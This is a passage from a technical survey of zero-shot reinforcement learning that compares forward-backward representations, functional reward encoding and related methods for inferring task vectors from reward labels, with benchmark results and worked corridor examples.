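To train F, the agent must estimate future visits from the next state. It assumes it will take the action its current policy would choose there, which is the one with the highest F · z. If the data never include that action, nothing corrects an overestimate, and the error spreads to earlier states through the recursion. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) found in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* that FB's predicted values rose as datasets became smaller and less varied, even though the policies earned little reward.

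Their remedy is conservative training, which treats unfamiliar actions as bad. The value-conservative version adds a penalty that lowers F · z for actions the policy might favour and raises it for actions in the data. It does this for many random task vectors, because the task is still unknown during training. In the maze whose data contained no leftward moves, this version reached both goals that standard FB missed.

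The measure-conservative version instead lowers the predicted visits, F · B(s), that follow an unfamiliar action. This lowers the action's value only if rewards are never negative, as Jeen and colleagues assume. If a wet floor carries a penalty, predicting fewer visits to it would make an unfamiliar action look better.

Jeen and colleagues tested both versions on 17 simulated tasks, with data from three exploration methods of different quality. The table gives scores aggregated over tasks.

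| Training data | FB | Measure-conservative | Value-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions from each dataset | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 |
| Full datasets from random actions only | 111 | 133 | 131 |

With little data, the value-conservative version improved on FB by 49%. It also scored 20% higher than CQL, a conservative algorithm trained separately on each task using that task's rewards. With the full datasets, the gains were only 4% to 6%, which fits the explanation that large and varied data leave fewer unfamiliar actions. Conservative training therefore does little harm when the data are good. But even with conservative training, scores on the small datasets were a little over half those on the full ones.

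The results were worse when the recordings came from controllers learning a single task. FB reached 10% of CQL's score on two simulated walking and running robots. The measure-conservative version reached about 56% and the value-conservative version about 68%. Jeen and colleagues think such narrow data require more careful tuning of the penalty.

In maze tests by Zheng and colleagues, the quality of the behaviour in the data mattered more than the data's coverage. Gaps in low-reward regions had little effect on FB or one-step FB, but data full of highly suboptimal movement lowered the scores of both.

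Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined the visits that trained FB networks predict. Many predictions were negative, which visits cannot be, and others were far too large. Measure-conservative training only partly corrected this, and enlarging the original networks did not improve performance. They attribute these errors to unfamiliar actions, a training signal that barely constrains the scale of the predictions, and networks that are not expressive enough. A small d can also contribute. In the four-state example, F · B(s) has opposite signs in the two pairs of states, so some predictions must be negative unless all are zero.

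BREEZE estimates the value of the next state from recorded actions only, using expectile regression, a kind of average that leans towards the higher values. If a state has two equally common recorded actions with values of 0 and 10, an expectile setting of 0.9 gives 9, where an ordinary average gives 5. An unrecorded action with an estimated value of 50 would not change this result. The policy then imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that score above this average.

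BREEZE also uses a diffusion model for the policy. This network turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent several different good actions in the same state. BREEZE generates a few candidate actions and takes the one with the highest F · z. It also uses attention-based networks for F and B. It achieved the best or nearly the best results on the exploration benchmark and on a simulated kitchen, but it is much more complicated than FB with a conservative penalty.

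BYOL-γ, one of the methods Zheng and colleagues compared, learns features by predicting the future in a compressed form. It trains a network to predict the features of a later recorded state from the current state and action, with a penalty that discourages the features from duplicating one another. The features depend only on recorded futures, so overestimating an action's value cannot distort them, though the policies still have to learn from the same data afterwards. On exploration data, BYOL-γ scored higher than FB on the four-legged robot (496 to 246) but lower on the walker (227 to 400) and the cheetah (127 to 271). On recordings of a noisy expert, it moved the cube in 13% of trials against FB's 2% and arranged the scene in 15% against 6%.

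## Reading a task from 32 labelled states: functional reward encoding

Successor features and FB turn a reward into a task vector with a fixed formula, usually from thousands of labelled states. Functional reward encoding (FRE) replaces the formula with a trained network that infers each new task from 32 labelled states. Frans, Park and colleagues proposed it in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. The network learns to do this by training on a large number of made-up rewards, so how well it does this depends heavily on which rewards are used.

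### Training the encoder

Each training step draws a random reward function from the reward prior, a distribution of made-up reward functions. The program picks 32 states from the stored data and computes their rewards. An encoder network takes the 32 state-reward pairs and outputs a task vector. A decoder network takes the task vector and a single state and predicts the reward there. It does this for eight other states, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

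The encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It receives no information about the order of the pairs, because they are an unordered set. It averages its outputs over the 32 pairs and uses the average to set the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which it draws the task vector.

The predictions depend on the training rewards, as the corridor shows. Suppose half of the training rewards give 1 in one random cell and 0 elsewhere, and the other half are ramps that rise evenly from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, in either direction. The encoder receives two labels, 0 for cell 1 and 1 for cell 5. One in five single-cell rewards and one in two ramps fit these labels, so the odds are 5 to 2 in favour of a ramp. A ramp gives cell 4 a reward of 0.75 and the single-cell reward gives it 0, so the best prediction for cell 4 is 5/7 × 0.75 = 0.54. If training had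 used only single-cell rewards, the prediction from the same two labels would have been 0.

### What the task vector keeps

Frans and colleagues express the aim of this training as an information bottleneck, which maximises

I(L_d; Z) − β I(L_e; Z)

Here Z is the task vector, L_e is the set of labels the encoder receives, L_d is the set the decoder must predict, and I is mutual information. The first term measures how much information the vector carries about rewards in other states. The second measures how much it retains about the particular labels it came from, and β sets the penalty for retaining it. The vector should therefore keep the general shape of the reward and drop details specific to the sample. The experiments used a β of 0.01, so the penalty was small.

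Neither term is practical to compute directly, so training maximises a lower bound, which is, up to a constant,

E[Σ log q(η(s) | s, z) − β KL(p(z | L_e) ‖ u(z))]

The sum runs over the decoder's states, η is the reward function and q is the probability that the decoder gives to the true reward. In practice, the sum becomes the squared error. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution p is from a standard normal distribution u. An encoder that ignored its labels could output u every time and incur no KL penalty, but the decoder would then get no information about the reward function.

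FRE trains its decoder to predict reward values, so doubling or shaping a reward changes the vector even though the task stays the same. FRE thus uses part of its vector for differences that EPIC would remove, and the policy has to learn separately that they don't matter. A more serious problem is that the vector may leave out differences that do matter, because a few states can determine which behaviour is best yet contribute little to the average squared error.

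### The reward prior and the policy

The prior mixes three families of rewards in equal parts:

- Goal-reaching rewards give −1 at every step until the agent reaches a goal state, which comes from the stored data.
- Random linear rewards are weighted sums of the numbers that describe the state. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and each has a 90% chance of being set to zero, so most of these rewards depend on only a few numbers.
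- Random network rewards are the outputs of untrained two-layer networks, clipped to between −1 and 1.

Goal rewards change abruptly from one state to the next, linear rewards change smoothly, and the network rewards fall in between. The rewards need some structure, because if each state's reward were an independent random draw, 32 labels would give no information about the reward of any other state.

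After training the encoder, Frans and colleagues freeze it and train one policy that takes the task vector as an input. At each update, they draw new reward functions from the prior, encode each from 32 labelled states, and score stored transitions with the full reward function. Freezing the encoder keeps the meaning of each vector fixed while the policy learns, and they found training in this order the most stable. In their maze experiments, they trained the encoder for 150,000 steps and the policy for 850,000.

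FRE trains the policy with implicit Q-learning, a standard algorithm for stored data. Like BREEZE, it estimates the value of the next state without evaluating actions that are missing from the data. The value network can depend on the task vector in any way, so FRE is not limited by a span as successor features are. For a new task, the agent labels 32 states, encodes them and starts to act.

### Results on three benchmarks

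Frans and colleagues tested FRE in three simulated settings. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot moves around a large maze. Its tasks are to reach goals, move in a given direction, follow rewards made by a noise generator and follow three hand-designed paths. ExORL provides exploration data for a two-legged walker and a cheetah, which must reach given poses or move at a given speed. In Kitchen, a robot arm has seven tasks, such as opening a microwave.

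Each agent was trained with five random seeds and tested for 20 episodes. FRE received 32 labelled states per task, while FB and successor features received 5,120, the number used in earlier work. The table also includes an agent trained only to reach goals, and OPAL, which learns skills by imitating recorded movement. OPAL tried ten skills on each new task and kept the best. Scores run from 0 to 100.

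| Task | FRE | FB | Successor features | Goal-only agent | OPAL, ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, goals | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 40.0 | 19.4 |
| Maze, directions | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | – | 39.4 |
| Maze, noise rewards | 21.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 | – | 27.3 |
| Maze, loop | 67.2 | 46.6 | 13.6 | – | 44.4 |
| Maze, edges | 60.0 | 23.5 | 2.2 | – | 85.0 |
| Maze, central corridor | 64.4 | 70.3 | 39.4 | – | 58.1 |
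| Walker, goals | 94 | 58 | 100 | 92 | 88 |
| Cheetah, goals | 58 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Walker, velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 | – | 8 |
| Cheetah, velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 | – | 17 |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 | 59 | 26 |
| Overall | 57 | 24 | 18 | – | 33 |

FRE had the best overall score by a wide margin, and it beat OPAL without running any trials. FRE clearly lost to FB on both velocity tasks. The path results are less certain than they look because FRE's standard deviation across seeds was 36 points on the loop and 38 in the central corridor.

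The overall score weights the three settings equally, so Kitchen counts for a third of it. Without Kitchen, FRE's lead over FB shrinks from 57 against 24 to 52 against 35.

### How much of the gain comes from the encoder?

FRE and FB differed in how they learned their policies, as well as in their task vectors. FRE used implicit Q-learning, whereas FB and successor features used an algorithm with no special protection against unfamiliar actions. In the maze, FRE, the goal-only agent and OPAL also received the robot's position sorted into 32 bins along each axis. Frans and colleagues do not list this binning for FB or successor features.

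The goal-only agent used the same code, network structure and learning algorithm as FRE, but no reward encoder. It scored 59 in Kitchen, close to FRE's 66, and 40.0 on maze goals against FRE's 48.8. Most of FRE's advantage over FB on these tasks could therefore come from the learning algorithm and practice at reaching goals. The encoder's contribution is clearer on tasks such as moving in a given direction or following a path, which a goal-only agent cannot be given.

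Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, attribute FB's poor results in this comparison to its lack of protection. They added advantage weighting, which trains the policy to imitate the better recorded actions, much as BREEZE does. On two Kitchen datasets, FB's scores rose from 4 and 5 to 47 and 48.5. These tests used the benchmark's original tasks instead of seven separate ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with FRE's 66. Even so, they show that FB's score of 3 is a poor guide to what it can do on Kitchen tasks.

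The same work may help explain FRE's losses, because in it advantage weighting made FB worse on data from random exploration. The walker and cheetah data also came from exploration, so implicit Q-learning, which relies on a similar kind of imitation, may have hurt FRE's performance there.

The prior could also be responsible. The stored states did not include the speed of the walker or cheetah, so Frans and colleagues had to add it to the encoder's input. If a state has 18 numbers and one of them is speed, only about one random linear reward in 60 depends on speed alone. The agent would then have had little practice on tasks like "run forwards". No experiment separates the two explanations.

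### When 32 labels are enough

Frans and colleagues gave FB and successor features 5,120 labels for consistency with earlier work, and did not test how few those methods need. Both would probably perform worse with 32. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), who use 10,000 labels in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, point out that a least-squares fit with 50 features has no unique solution below about 50 labels and remains very sensitive to noise just above that. FB's average can be computed from any number of labels, but its sampling error is about 13 times as large with 32 as with 5,120.

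FRE avoids the problem by filling the gaps with what it learned from the prior. A least-squares fit can also include prior assumptions, for example by penalising large weights, and comparing FRE with such a fit at 32 labels would be a fairer test. However, FRE's encoder takes a fixed number of labels, so a user with 5,000 labels cannot simply supply them all.

When rewards are rare, a random sample of states may contain no useful labels. If 1% of the stored states carry a reward, a sample of 32 misses all of them 72% of the time. During training, Frans and colleagues included the goal among the 32 states whenever they drew a goal-reaching reward. Someone with a new goal-reaching task would have to do the same, which requires knowing at least one rewarded state.

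The saving also matters little when the reward is a formula, since a computer can label 5,120 stored states almost instantly, but it is valuable when labels are hard to obtain. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that works from camera images, where judging success from a single image is difficult and resource-intensive. A person could plausibly label 32 images in a few minutes. If the reward becomes visible only when the agent acts, as with electricity prices or direct feedback from a user, states can't be labelled in advance. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) argue that the agent then has to explore.

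### Which training rewards matter

To see how much the prior matters, Frans and colleagues trained agents in the maze on every combination of the three reward families. All agents had the same training budget, so the agent trained on all three families saw a third as many goals as the goal-only FRE agent.

| Training rewards | Goals | Directions | Noise rewards | Paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
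| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Goals | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |

On two of the four kinds of task, success depended almost entirely on whether training had included the matching family of reward functions. Agents trained on linear rewards scored between 48 and 67 on direction tasks, and the others scored below 7. Agents trained on goals scored at least 49 on goal tasks, and the others scored at most 24. Training on random networks did not teach the agent to move in a chosen direction, even though such networks can in principle approximate any reward.

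The paths are better evidence of generalisation because they were not used in training. The agent trained only on linear rewards still scored 50.5 on them, and the agent trained only on networks scored 65.4. The prior did matter, since the agent trained only on goals scored 8.3.

Frans and colleagues conclude that performance grows smoothly as the training rewards become more diverse, but the table only partly supports this. Adding random networks to goals and linear rewards raised the average from 46.9 to 47.3, well within the variation between seeds. Scores rose on paths and noise rewards but fell on goals and directions. The main gain came from combining goals with linear rewards, the two families that closely resemble test tasks.

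Each agent's encoder and policy trained on the same rewards, so a low score could mean that the encoder represented the task incorrectly or that the policy had never trained on it. As with the linear methods, a user can check for an encoding error in advance, here by comparing the decoder's predictions with a few extra labels. A good match does not rule out a problem with the policy. In some maze runs, the robot also failed because it entered states unlike those in the data.

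In another test, Frans and colleagues added rewards that suited the expected tasks, such as random functions of position alone or of velocity alone. FRE could use this knowledge of the tasks without changes to its networks or training algorithm. Adding such rewards is useful when someone knows roughly what the robot will have to do. It also moves the method closer to ordinary multi-task training, in which the designer chooses the tasks beforehand.

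### An ad hoc prior

Frans and colleagues call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc" and say it is unclear whether any single prior would be best in general. The choice matters, as the ablation shows, because a user whose task resembles none of the three families has no guarantee that the agent will do well. The paper offers no measure of how similar a task must be to those families for the agent to succeed. Di Ventura and colleagues likewise conclude that generalisation depends critically on how well the prior covers plausible later tasks.

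FB and successor features also depend on a prior over rewards, since the random task vectors they train on stand for made-up rewards. FRE makes the prior explicit, so a designer can inspect and change it. Ollivier has since shown that the best features for successor-feature methods can be learned for a wide range of priors. This helps a designer who has already chosen a prior, but it doesn't show which one to choose.

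### Comparisons since 2024

Several later rankings leave out FRE. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compares its method with FB and two others, and Nakshbandi and colleagues compare nine methods. Nakshbandi and colleagues tuned each older method separately for each domain, and FB came third on locomotion and second on a mix of mazes, puzzles and manipulation. It reached the goal in 73% of trials in a medium maze and 37% in a large one. FB had scored zero on goals in the 2024 test, which used different mazes and data, but the later results add to the evidence that it performed well below its best in that test.

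Cetin and colleagues also tested the idea behind FRE, that a linear link between rewards and task vectors limits agents. Their version of FB computes the task vector in blocks. The first block gives a rough description of the reward, and the features for later blocks depend on it. If the first block places the reward in the top left of a room, for example, the next can use features that are precise in that corner. They prove that two blocks are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to task vectors.

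The practical gain was modest. With 100,000 labelled states per task, the blocks raised the scores of a simulated arm that had to reach precise positions by about 15%. In Kitchen they added about five points, after advantage weighting had added more than 40. Cetin and colleagues suggest that limited data or simple environments, rather than the linear link, may hold agents back in these tests. This weakens the case for FRE's nonlinear encoder as a source of better behaviour, but does not count against its ability to work from few labels.

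*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) improves the linear methods without retraining the agent. Its method is meant to correct the tendency of least squares to misjudge rare high-reward states. It starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high- and low-reward states, while a penalty keeps the predictions close to the original fit. With FB, this raised success from 77.5% to 88.8% in a medium maze but lowered it from 51.5% to 45.7% in one of the larger mazes.

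## Rewards unlike those used in training

An FRE agent trained only on goals could not follow a direction, because its training had left out a whole family of rewards. A new reward can also be unfamiliar because it mixes familiar rewards in new proportions, depends on something the features don't measure, or can be earned only in states that rarely appear in the data. Jeen describes two strategies for dealing with such differences. One is to train on so many tasks that a new task probably resembles one of them. The other is to expect a mismatch and design the agent to handle it.

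### Where a new reward can lie

*Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu, 2025) sorts new tasks by where they lie relative to the training tasks. Suppose the warehouse robot has trained on one task that rewards carrying the red crate, with task vector (1, 0), and another that rewards carrying the blue crate, with vector (0, 1). The first three rows of the table follow the paper's scheme, and the last adds a case that the scheme doesn't treat separately.

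| Position of the new reward | Example | What is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Between the training rewards | (0.5, 0.5), half a point for each crate | The policy, if it has to combine behaviours |
| Outside them, but in their span | (1, −1), carry red and avoid blue | The policy, which never trained with penalties |
| Outside the span | A bonus for carrying both crates at once | The task vector |
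| In the span of the features, but on rare states | A reward for carrying a glass crate, which has its own feature but appears in 0.1% of the data | The predictions of what each policy will do |

The reward vector (20, 20) is far from both training tasks, but it has the same best policy as (0.5, 0.5) because scaling a reward doesn't change the best policy.

Ingebrand and colleagues tested their scheme with a function encoder, a set of networks called basis functions whose weighted sums reproduce the training functions. Least squares finds the weights for a new function. In the simplest test, they trained the encoder on quadratics with coefficients between −3 and 3, and it then reproduced quadratics with coefficients up to 20 almost perfectly. An autoencoder failed on these because it had learned to output only curves like those it had trained on.

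They also tried cubic curves, which lie outside the span of the quadratics. With three basis functions, the encoder could only return the closest quadratic. With 100, it fitted the cubics reasonably well, because quadratics take up only three dimensions and least squares could use the other 97 to fit the new shape. This good fit would help an agent less than it seems to, because a policy that takes the weights as input would have trained only on the combinations that quadratics produce, and a cubic would give it an unfamiliar one.

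None of these tests measured return. The others involved classifying images, locating a camera and predicting how a simulated robot with altered limbs would move. An earlier paper, *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024), applied the method to rewards, using the weights as the task vector. It proves that the encoding is linear, so an encoder that represents two rewards well also represents any weighted sum of them. In a version of Ms. Pac-Man where the agent had to reach a goal, the method's success rate was 20% higher than that of other multi-task methods. But the training set included every reward function used in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how performance changes as rewards become less like those used in training.

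Rupf and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They split a reward into the part that the features can express and a remainder e(s), then changed the size of the remainder:

r(s) = φ(s) · z + α e(s)

The reward is in the span when α is 0, equals the original when α is 1, and moves further from the span as α grows. The paper compared least squares on separately collected labels with its own method, which collects labels by acting in the environment. In some tasks the paper's method did slightly worse at the same misfit, possibly because it also uses the linear model to decide which labels to collect. The results became noisy once the misfit was far larger than that of the usual benchmark rewards.

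Rupf and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not give a clean relationship between distance and return. Raising α can also make the reward larger, so return can go up while the fit gets worse. Dividing each return by the best possible return for the same reward would remove this problem, but would require training a separate agent for every value of α.

### Random tasks that hardly distinguish behaviours

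Universal successor features and FB usually train on task vectors drawn evenly from all directions. Bendib and colleagues give a formula that shows why most of these tasks barely distinguish between policies when there are many features. This training is therefore worse preparation for rewards in the span of the features than it seems.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the policies' feature totals, which records how much the totals differ between policies. On a task with vector z, the variance of return across policies is zᵀΣz. If z is a random vector of length 1 with d numbers, the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix divided by d. The average variance of return is therefore

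(λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λ_d) / d

where the λs are the eigenvalues of Σ, the variances along d perpendicular directions.

For example, suppose a robot's behaviours differ in only two directions, with a variance of 50 in each. A random task has an average variance of 10 if there are 10 features, and 0.1 if there are 1,000. A task vector that points along one of the two directions has a variance of 50 in both cases.

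The average goes to zero only if the sum of the eigenvalues grows more slowly than d. Bendib and colleagues assume this, arguing that an environment allows a limited range of behaviour and each added feature eventually captures less of it. Whether the assumption holds also depends on how the features are scaled. If every feature vector has length 1, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ)², so the average must go to zero, but if the vectors get longer as features are added, the sum can grow as fast as d.

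A small variance does harm when the differences between policies shrink while the errors in the agent's estimates stay the same size. It is not a problem in itself, since multiplying every reward by 10 would make the variance 100 times larger without making the task easier.

Bendib and colleagues' remedy is to derive the training tasks from the data. They cut 10,000 stretches of random length from the recordings, sum the discounted features along each one and scale the result to length 1. Among vectors of length 1, this one gives the recorded stretch the highest reward, although another behaviour may earn more on the same task. They then fit a mixture of normal distributions to these vectors and draw training tasks from it, leaving the rest of the training unchanged.

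The table compares ways of drawing the vectors on three simulated robots.

| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of recordings | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Distribution fitted to the stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole recordings worked badly because each contains several behaviours, and a four-legged robot that falls over spends much of the recording on the ground. The 20% gain is an average over seven ways of learning features. The new method's advantage grew with the number of features. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on random directions almost completely failed on the cheetah and walker, while the new method's scores stayed fairly stable. Di Ventura and colleagues found that longer task vectors are harder to generalise over, but that alone would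 have hurt both kinds of training.

It is less clear whether the method helps with tasks absent from the data. The recordings came from an exploration method that seeks out unfamiliar states. They were not collected with running or jumping in mind, but they probably contain fragments of both. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that training may underrepresent behaviours that are possible but rare in the data. They did not remove a behaviour from the recordings and then test the method on it.

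The warehouse robot's training could have such a gap. Its features are 0 or 1, so their totals along any recording are never negative, and no vector taken directly from the data can contain a penalty. The robot would therefore rarely or never train on "carry red and avoid blue". This gap is less likely when features can be positive or negative.

Mixing random directions back in as a precaution lowered scores for almost every method in Bendib and colleagues' tests. But the test tasks were ordinary movements such as walking and flipping, so the tests could not show whether the precaution helps on stranger tasks.

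### Why sparse rewards defeat least squares

Better training tasks can't help if the agent computes the wrong task vector. This risk is greatest when the reward is zero almost everywhere, as in goal-reaching tasks.

Suppose a corridor has 100 equally common cells, with a reward of 1 in cell 100 and 0 elsewhere. The agent has ten features, each marking a stretch of ten cells. Least squares predicts a reward of 0.1 in each of cells 91 to 100, so the agent can find the right stretch but not the right cell within it, even with more labels.

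Having too few labels is a separate problem, because a small random sample, such as FRE's 32 labels, may miss the goal completely. Even with 1,000 labels, the prediction for the last stretch typically varies by about 0.03 either way.

Nakshbandi and colleagues express the two problems as a sum. If the labels contain random noise with variance σ², the average squared error of the fitted reward over N labelled states is

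‖(I − P)r‖² / N + σ²m / N

Here r lists the true rewards and P projects them onto the rewards that the features can express. The first term is therefore the span error. The second term, in which m is the number of independent features, is the estimation variance. With 50 features and 10,000 labels, it is only 0.5% of the noise variance.

If the reward is a formula, the labels have no noise and the second term is zero. But the formula covers only the labelled states. Elsewhere, the part of the reward that the features can't express acts much like noise, because the fit depends on which states were sampled. When every feature is active in every state, a few rewarded labels change all the weights, which creates small false rewards far from the goal.

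Nakshbandi and colleagues address this by changing the features of TD-JEPA, which Bagatella and colleagues introduced in 2025. TD-JEPA trains one encoder to compress the state and another to produce the features from which rewards are built. A predictor takes the compressed state, an action and a task vector, and learns to predict the features that the policy for that task vector will encounter. As with successor features, it learns by comparing its predictions at successive steps. A second predictor does the reverse, predicting compressed states from reward features.

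The new version, Sparse-TD-JEPA, adds one line of code. It scales each state's features to a fixed length and penalises the sum of their absolute values. With four features, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but their sums are 2 and 4. Because the length is fixed, training can't lower the penalty by shrinking all the features, only by concentrating each state's activity in fewer of them.

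They tested the change on 65 tasks in 13 domains. The average return on the DeepMind Control tasks, which cover locomotion and moving a point mass, rose from 661 to 714. On OGBench, a benchmark of mazes, puzzles and manipulation, the average success rate rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. The first two rows below are returns out of 1,000 and the rest are success rates in percent. The last column gives the best of seven other methods.

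| Domain | TD-JEPA | Sparse-TD-JEPA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 785 | 814 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot | 691 | 801 | 709 |
| Large maze | 57.2 | 70.6 | 58.4 |
| Large maze, short recordings | 40.6 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| Medium maze, exploration data | 20.2 | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Puzzle | 15.6 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Moving one cube | 34.2 | 46.0 | 79.4 |
| Moving two cubes | 3.6 | 6.4 | 20.0 |

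Sparse-TD-JEPA beat TD-JEPA in all 13 domains and had the highest average in nine of them. Its gains in the mazes were large, but the cube results show that other features can matter much more than sparsity.

Nakshbandi and colleagues attribute the gains to a sharper predicted reward. In maps of two mazes, the original features predicted a high reward across nearly the whole room containing the goal, while the sparse features produced a peak at the goal itself. They also measured how well the predicted reward tracked the distance to the goal or, in the locomotion tasks, the true reward. The sparse features did clearly better in six of nine domains, and the margin hardly changed as labels were added. They conclude that the penalty reduces span error and not estimation variance.

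The conclusion is plausible, but this test was almost certain to support it because it started at 10,000 labels, where the estimation variance was already very small. The explanation also doesn't account for every gain. In the large maze, success rose by 13.4 points although the features didn't track the distance to the goal significantly better. In the puzzle, success rose even though neither set of features tracked that distance at all. The penalty may also make the policies easier to learn.

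### Training features for the rewards you expect

TD-JEPA and FB learn features by predicting the future, and these features are meant to suit later rewards too. Ollivier instead proposes training the features directly for a stated reward prior. He defines the zero-shot loss as the negative of the agent's average return over rewards drawn from the prior, when it turns each reward into a task vector and follows the matching policy.

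For one broad class, Gaussian priors, the loss becomes

−E[φ(s) · z] / (1 − γ)

where the average is over random task vectors and over the states that each vector's policy visits. The task vectors come from a normal distribution that depends on the features. Training can then alternate between two steps. One improves each policy for the reward φ · z. The other changes the features to raise φ · z in the states which that policy visits. The agent never has to generate a complete reward function, which would be impossible for some priors in continuous environments.

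The simplest Gaussian prior is white noise, which gives each state an independent random reward. Ollivier shows that under this prior, successor features are best used in the usual way, by projecting the reward onto the features and optimising the projection. People who use them this way therefore assume, perhaps unknowingly, that the reward in one state reveals nothing about the reward in neighbouring states. Another Gaussian prior favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. Ollivier also derives training methods for sparse priors, in which one or several random states contain all the reward.

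The best features for a prior over rewards can look strange. If the agent can reach any state and travel time hardly matters, the best single feature under any Gaussian prior is nonzero in only two states. The agent compares the rewards in those two states, goes to the better one and ignores rewards everywhere else. A smoother prior only changes which two states the agent compares.

The five-cell corridor shows why this is optimal and what its drawback is. Suppose the rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With feature values of 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, the robot goes to the better end and earns an average of 0.56 per step once it arrives. With values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, it earns 0.50. The first feature gives a higher average because it excludes rewards from the middle cells, where the robot will not stop.

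Suppose the real tasks are goals, with a reward of 1 in a single cell. Under the narrow feature, goals in cells 2, 3 and 4 all have a task vector of zero, so even policies retrained for goals could reach at most three of the five cells. The second feature gives each goal a different vector, so retrained policies could reach all five. An error in the prior can therefore lead to features that discard information about the task, causing a loss that later policy training can't repair.

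Ollivier suggests mixing priors, which is easy because the loss for a mixture is the weighted average of the separate losses, and training can switch between them at random. He says it is unclear how far this would prevent overly narrow features. Another option is to penalise variation in return across tasks, since an agent can have a good average and still fail badly on some rewards. His paper gives proofs and algorithms but no experiments, so it doesn't show whether features trained this way would beat FB on benchmarks.

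### Features that depend on the task

All of these methods project the reward onto one fixed set of features. The block-by-block task vectors of Cetin and colleagues avoid this with auto-regressive features, which depend on the blocks already computed:

z₁ = E[B₁(s) r(s)]

z₂ = E[B₂(s, z₁) r(s)]

and so on, with four or eight blocks in the experiments. In the 100-cell corridor, the first block could have ten features that mark stretches of ten cells. If z₁ points to the last stretch, the ten features of the second block could mark cells 91 to 100 individually. Twenty numbers would then represent the reward for any single goal exactly, whereas a fixed set would need 100 features to do so.

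The agent still has limited precision to allocate. With two goals in different stretches, the second block has to cover 20 cells with ten features. The rewards such an agent represents exactly form a curved surface instead of a flat space, so it may represent two rewards exactly but not their sum.

FB's optimality theorem still holds if the factorisation is exact. The agent must find a task vector consistent with the features that vector selects, which it can always do by computing the blocks in order. This takes several passes through the network once the reward is known. Training is also somewhat noisier, because B now varies with the task.

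Cetin and colleagues ran one of the few tests that separate tasks represented in the data from new ones. They built the data from recordings of agents learning a few standard tasks on each of four simulated robots, then tested on both those tasks and others. On the new tasks, auto-regressive features raised scores slightly for the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, but not for the humanoid. The features gave no such advantage when agents trained on exploration data.

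The difference was clearer for successor features based on the Laplacian. They did well on the recorded agents' own tasks, and their weakness showed only on the new tasks, where they did worse than FB. Cetin and colleagues suggest that this is because Laplacian features describe how the agents moved, which ties the features to their tasks.

### Checks before the robot moves

The most direct check is to set aside some labelled states, fit the task vector on the others and compare the predicted rewards with the true ones. When rewards are sparse, the average error can be low even if the fit is poor. In the 100-cell corridor, the mean squared error is 0.009, but predicting zero everywhere would give 0.010. The fit explains only about 9% of the variance in the reward. The error in the goal cell is 0.9, so it helps to check the states with the highest rewards separately.

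A second check is to fit the vector separately on each half of the labels. If the two vectors select clearly different behaviours, the choice of behaviour depends on which labels were sampled. This check detects estimation variance but not span error, because both halves can produce the same wrong vector.

For a small library of stored policies, a user can calculate the distance from a new task to the nearest training task. This distance is less useful when training draws random directions. Even the closest of a million random 50-dimensional vectors is typically about 50 degrees away from the new task, so familiar and unfamiliar tasks would look equally distant.

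A more useful calculation, suggested by Bendib and colleagues' formula, is to score the stored recordings with the new reward and measure how much their returns differ. If the returns are nearly equal, the data contain little evidence about which behaviour is better, even if the reward fit is perfect.

The fit can be perfect because the data contain no rewarded states. If the recordings include no states at the door, every label for the door task is 0, and a task vector of zero predicts them all correctly. When the reward is a formula, the user can also evaluate it on plausible states that are not in the data. If the highest reward among those states is far above any in the recordings, the agent has never seen the states that matter most.

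As with FRE, the policy can be weak even when the fit is good. For the glass crate, the fit has no error, but the agent has seen too few examples to learn to pick it up. Continued training can make this kind of weakness worse without any sign in the training error. When Ingebrand and colleagues predicted the movement of robots with longer limbs than any in training, an autoencoder was briefly the most accurate method, then got worse as training continued.

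A poor fit also doesn't guarantee failure, as the puzzle results of Nakshbandi and colleagues show. No published threshold separates safe errors from dangerous ones. A designer with a simulator could estimate one for a particular agent by repeating Rupf and colleagues' experiment before any real task arrives. The designer would construct rewards with a known misfit, run the policies that the agent selects, and record how much return they lose.

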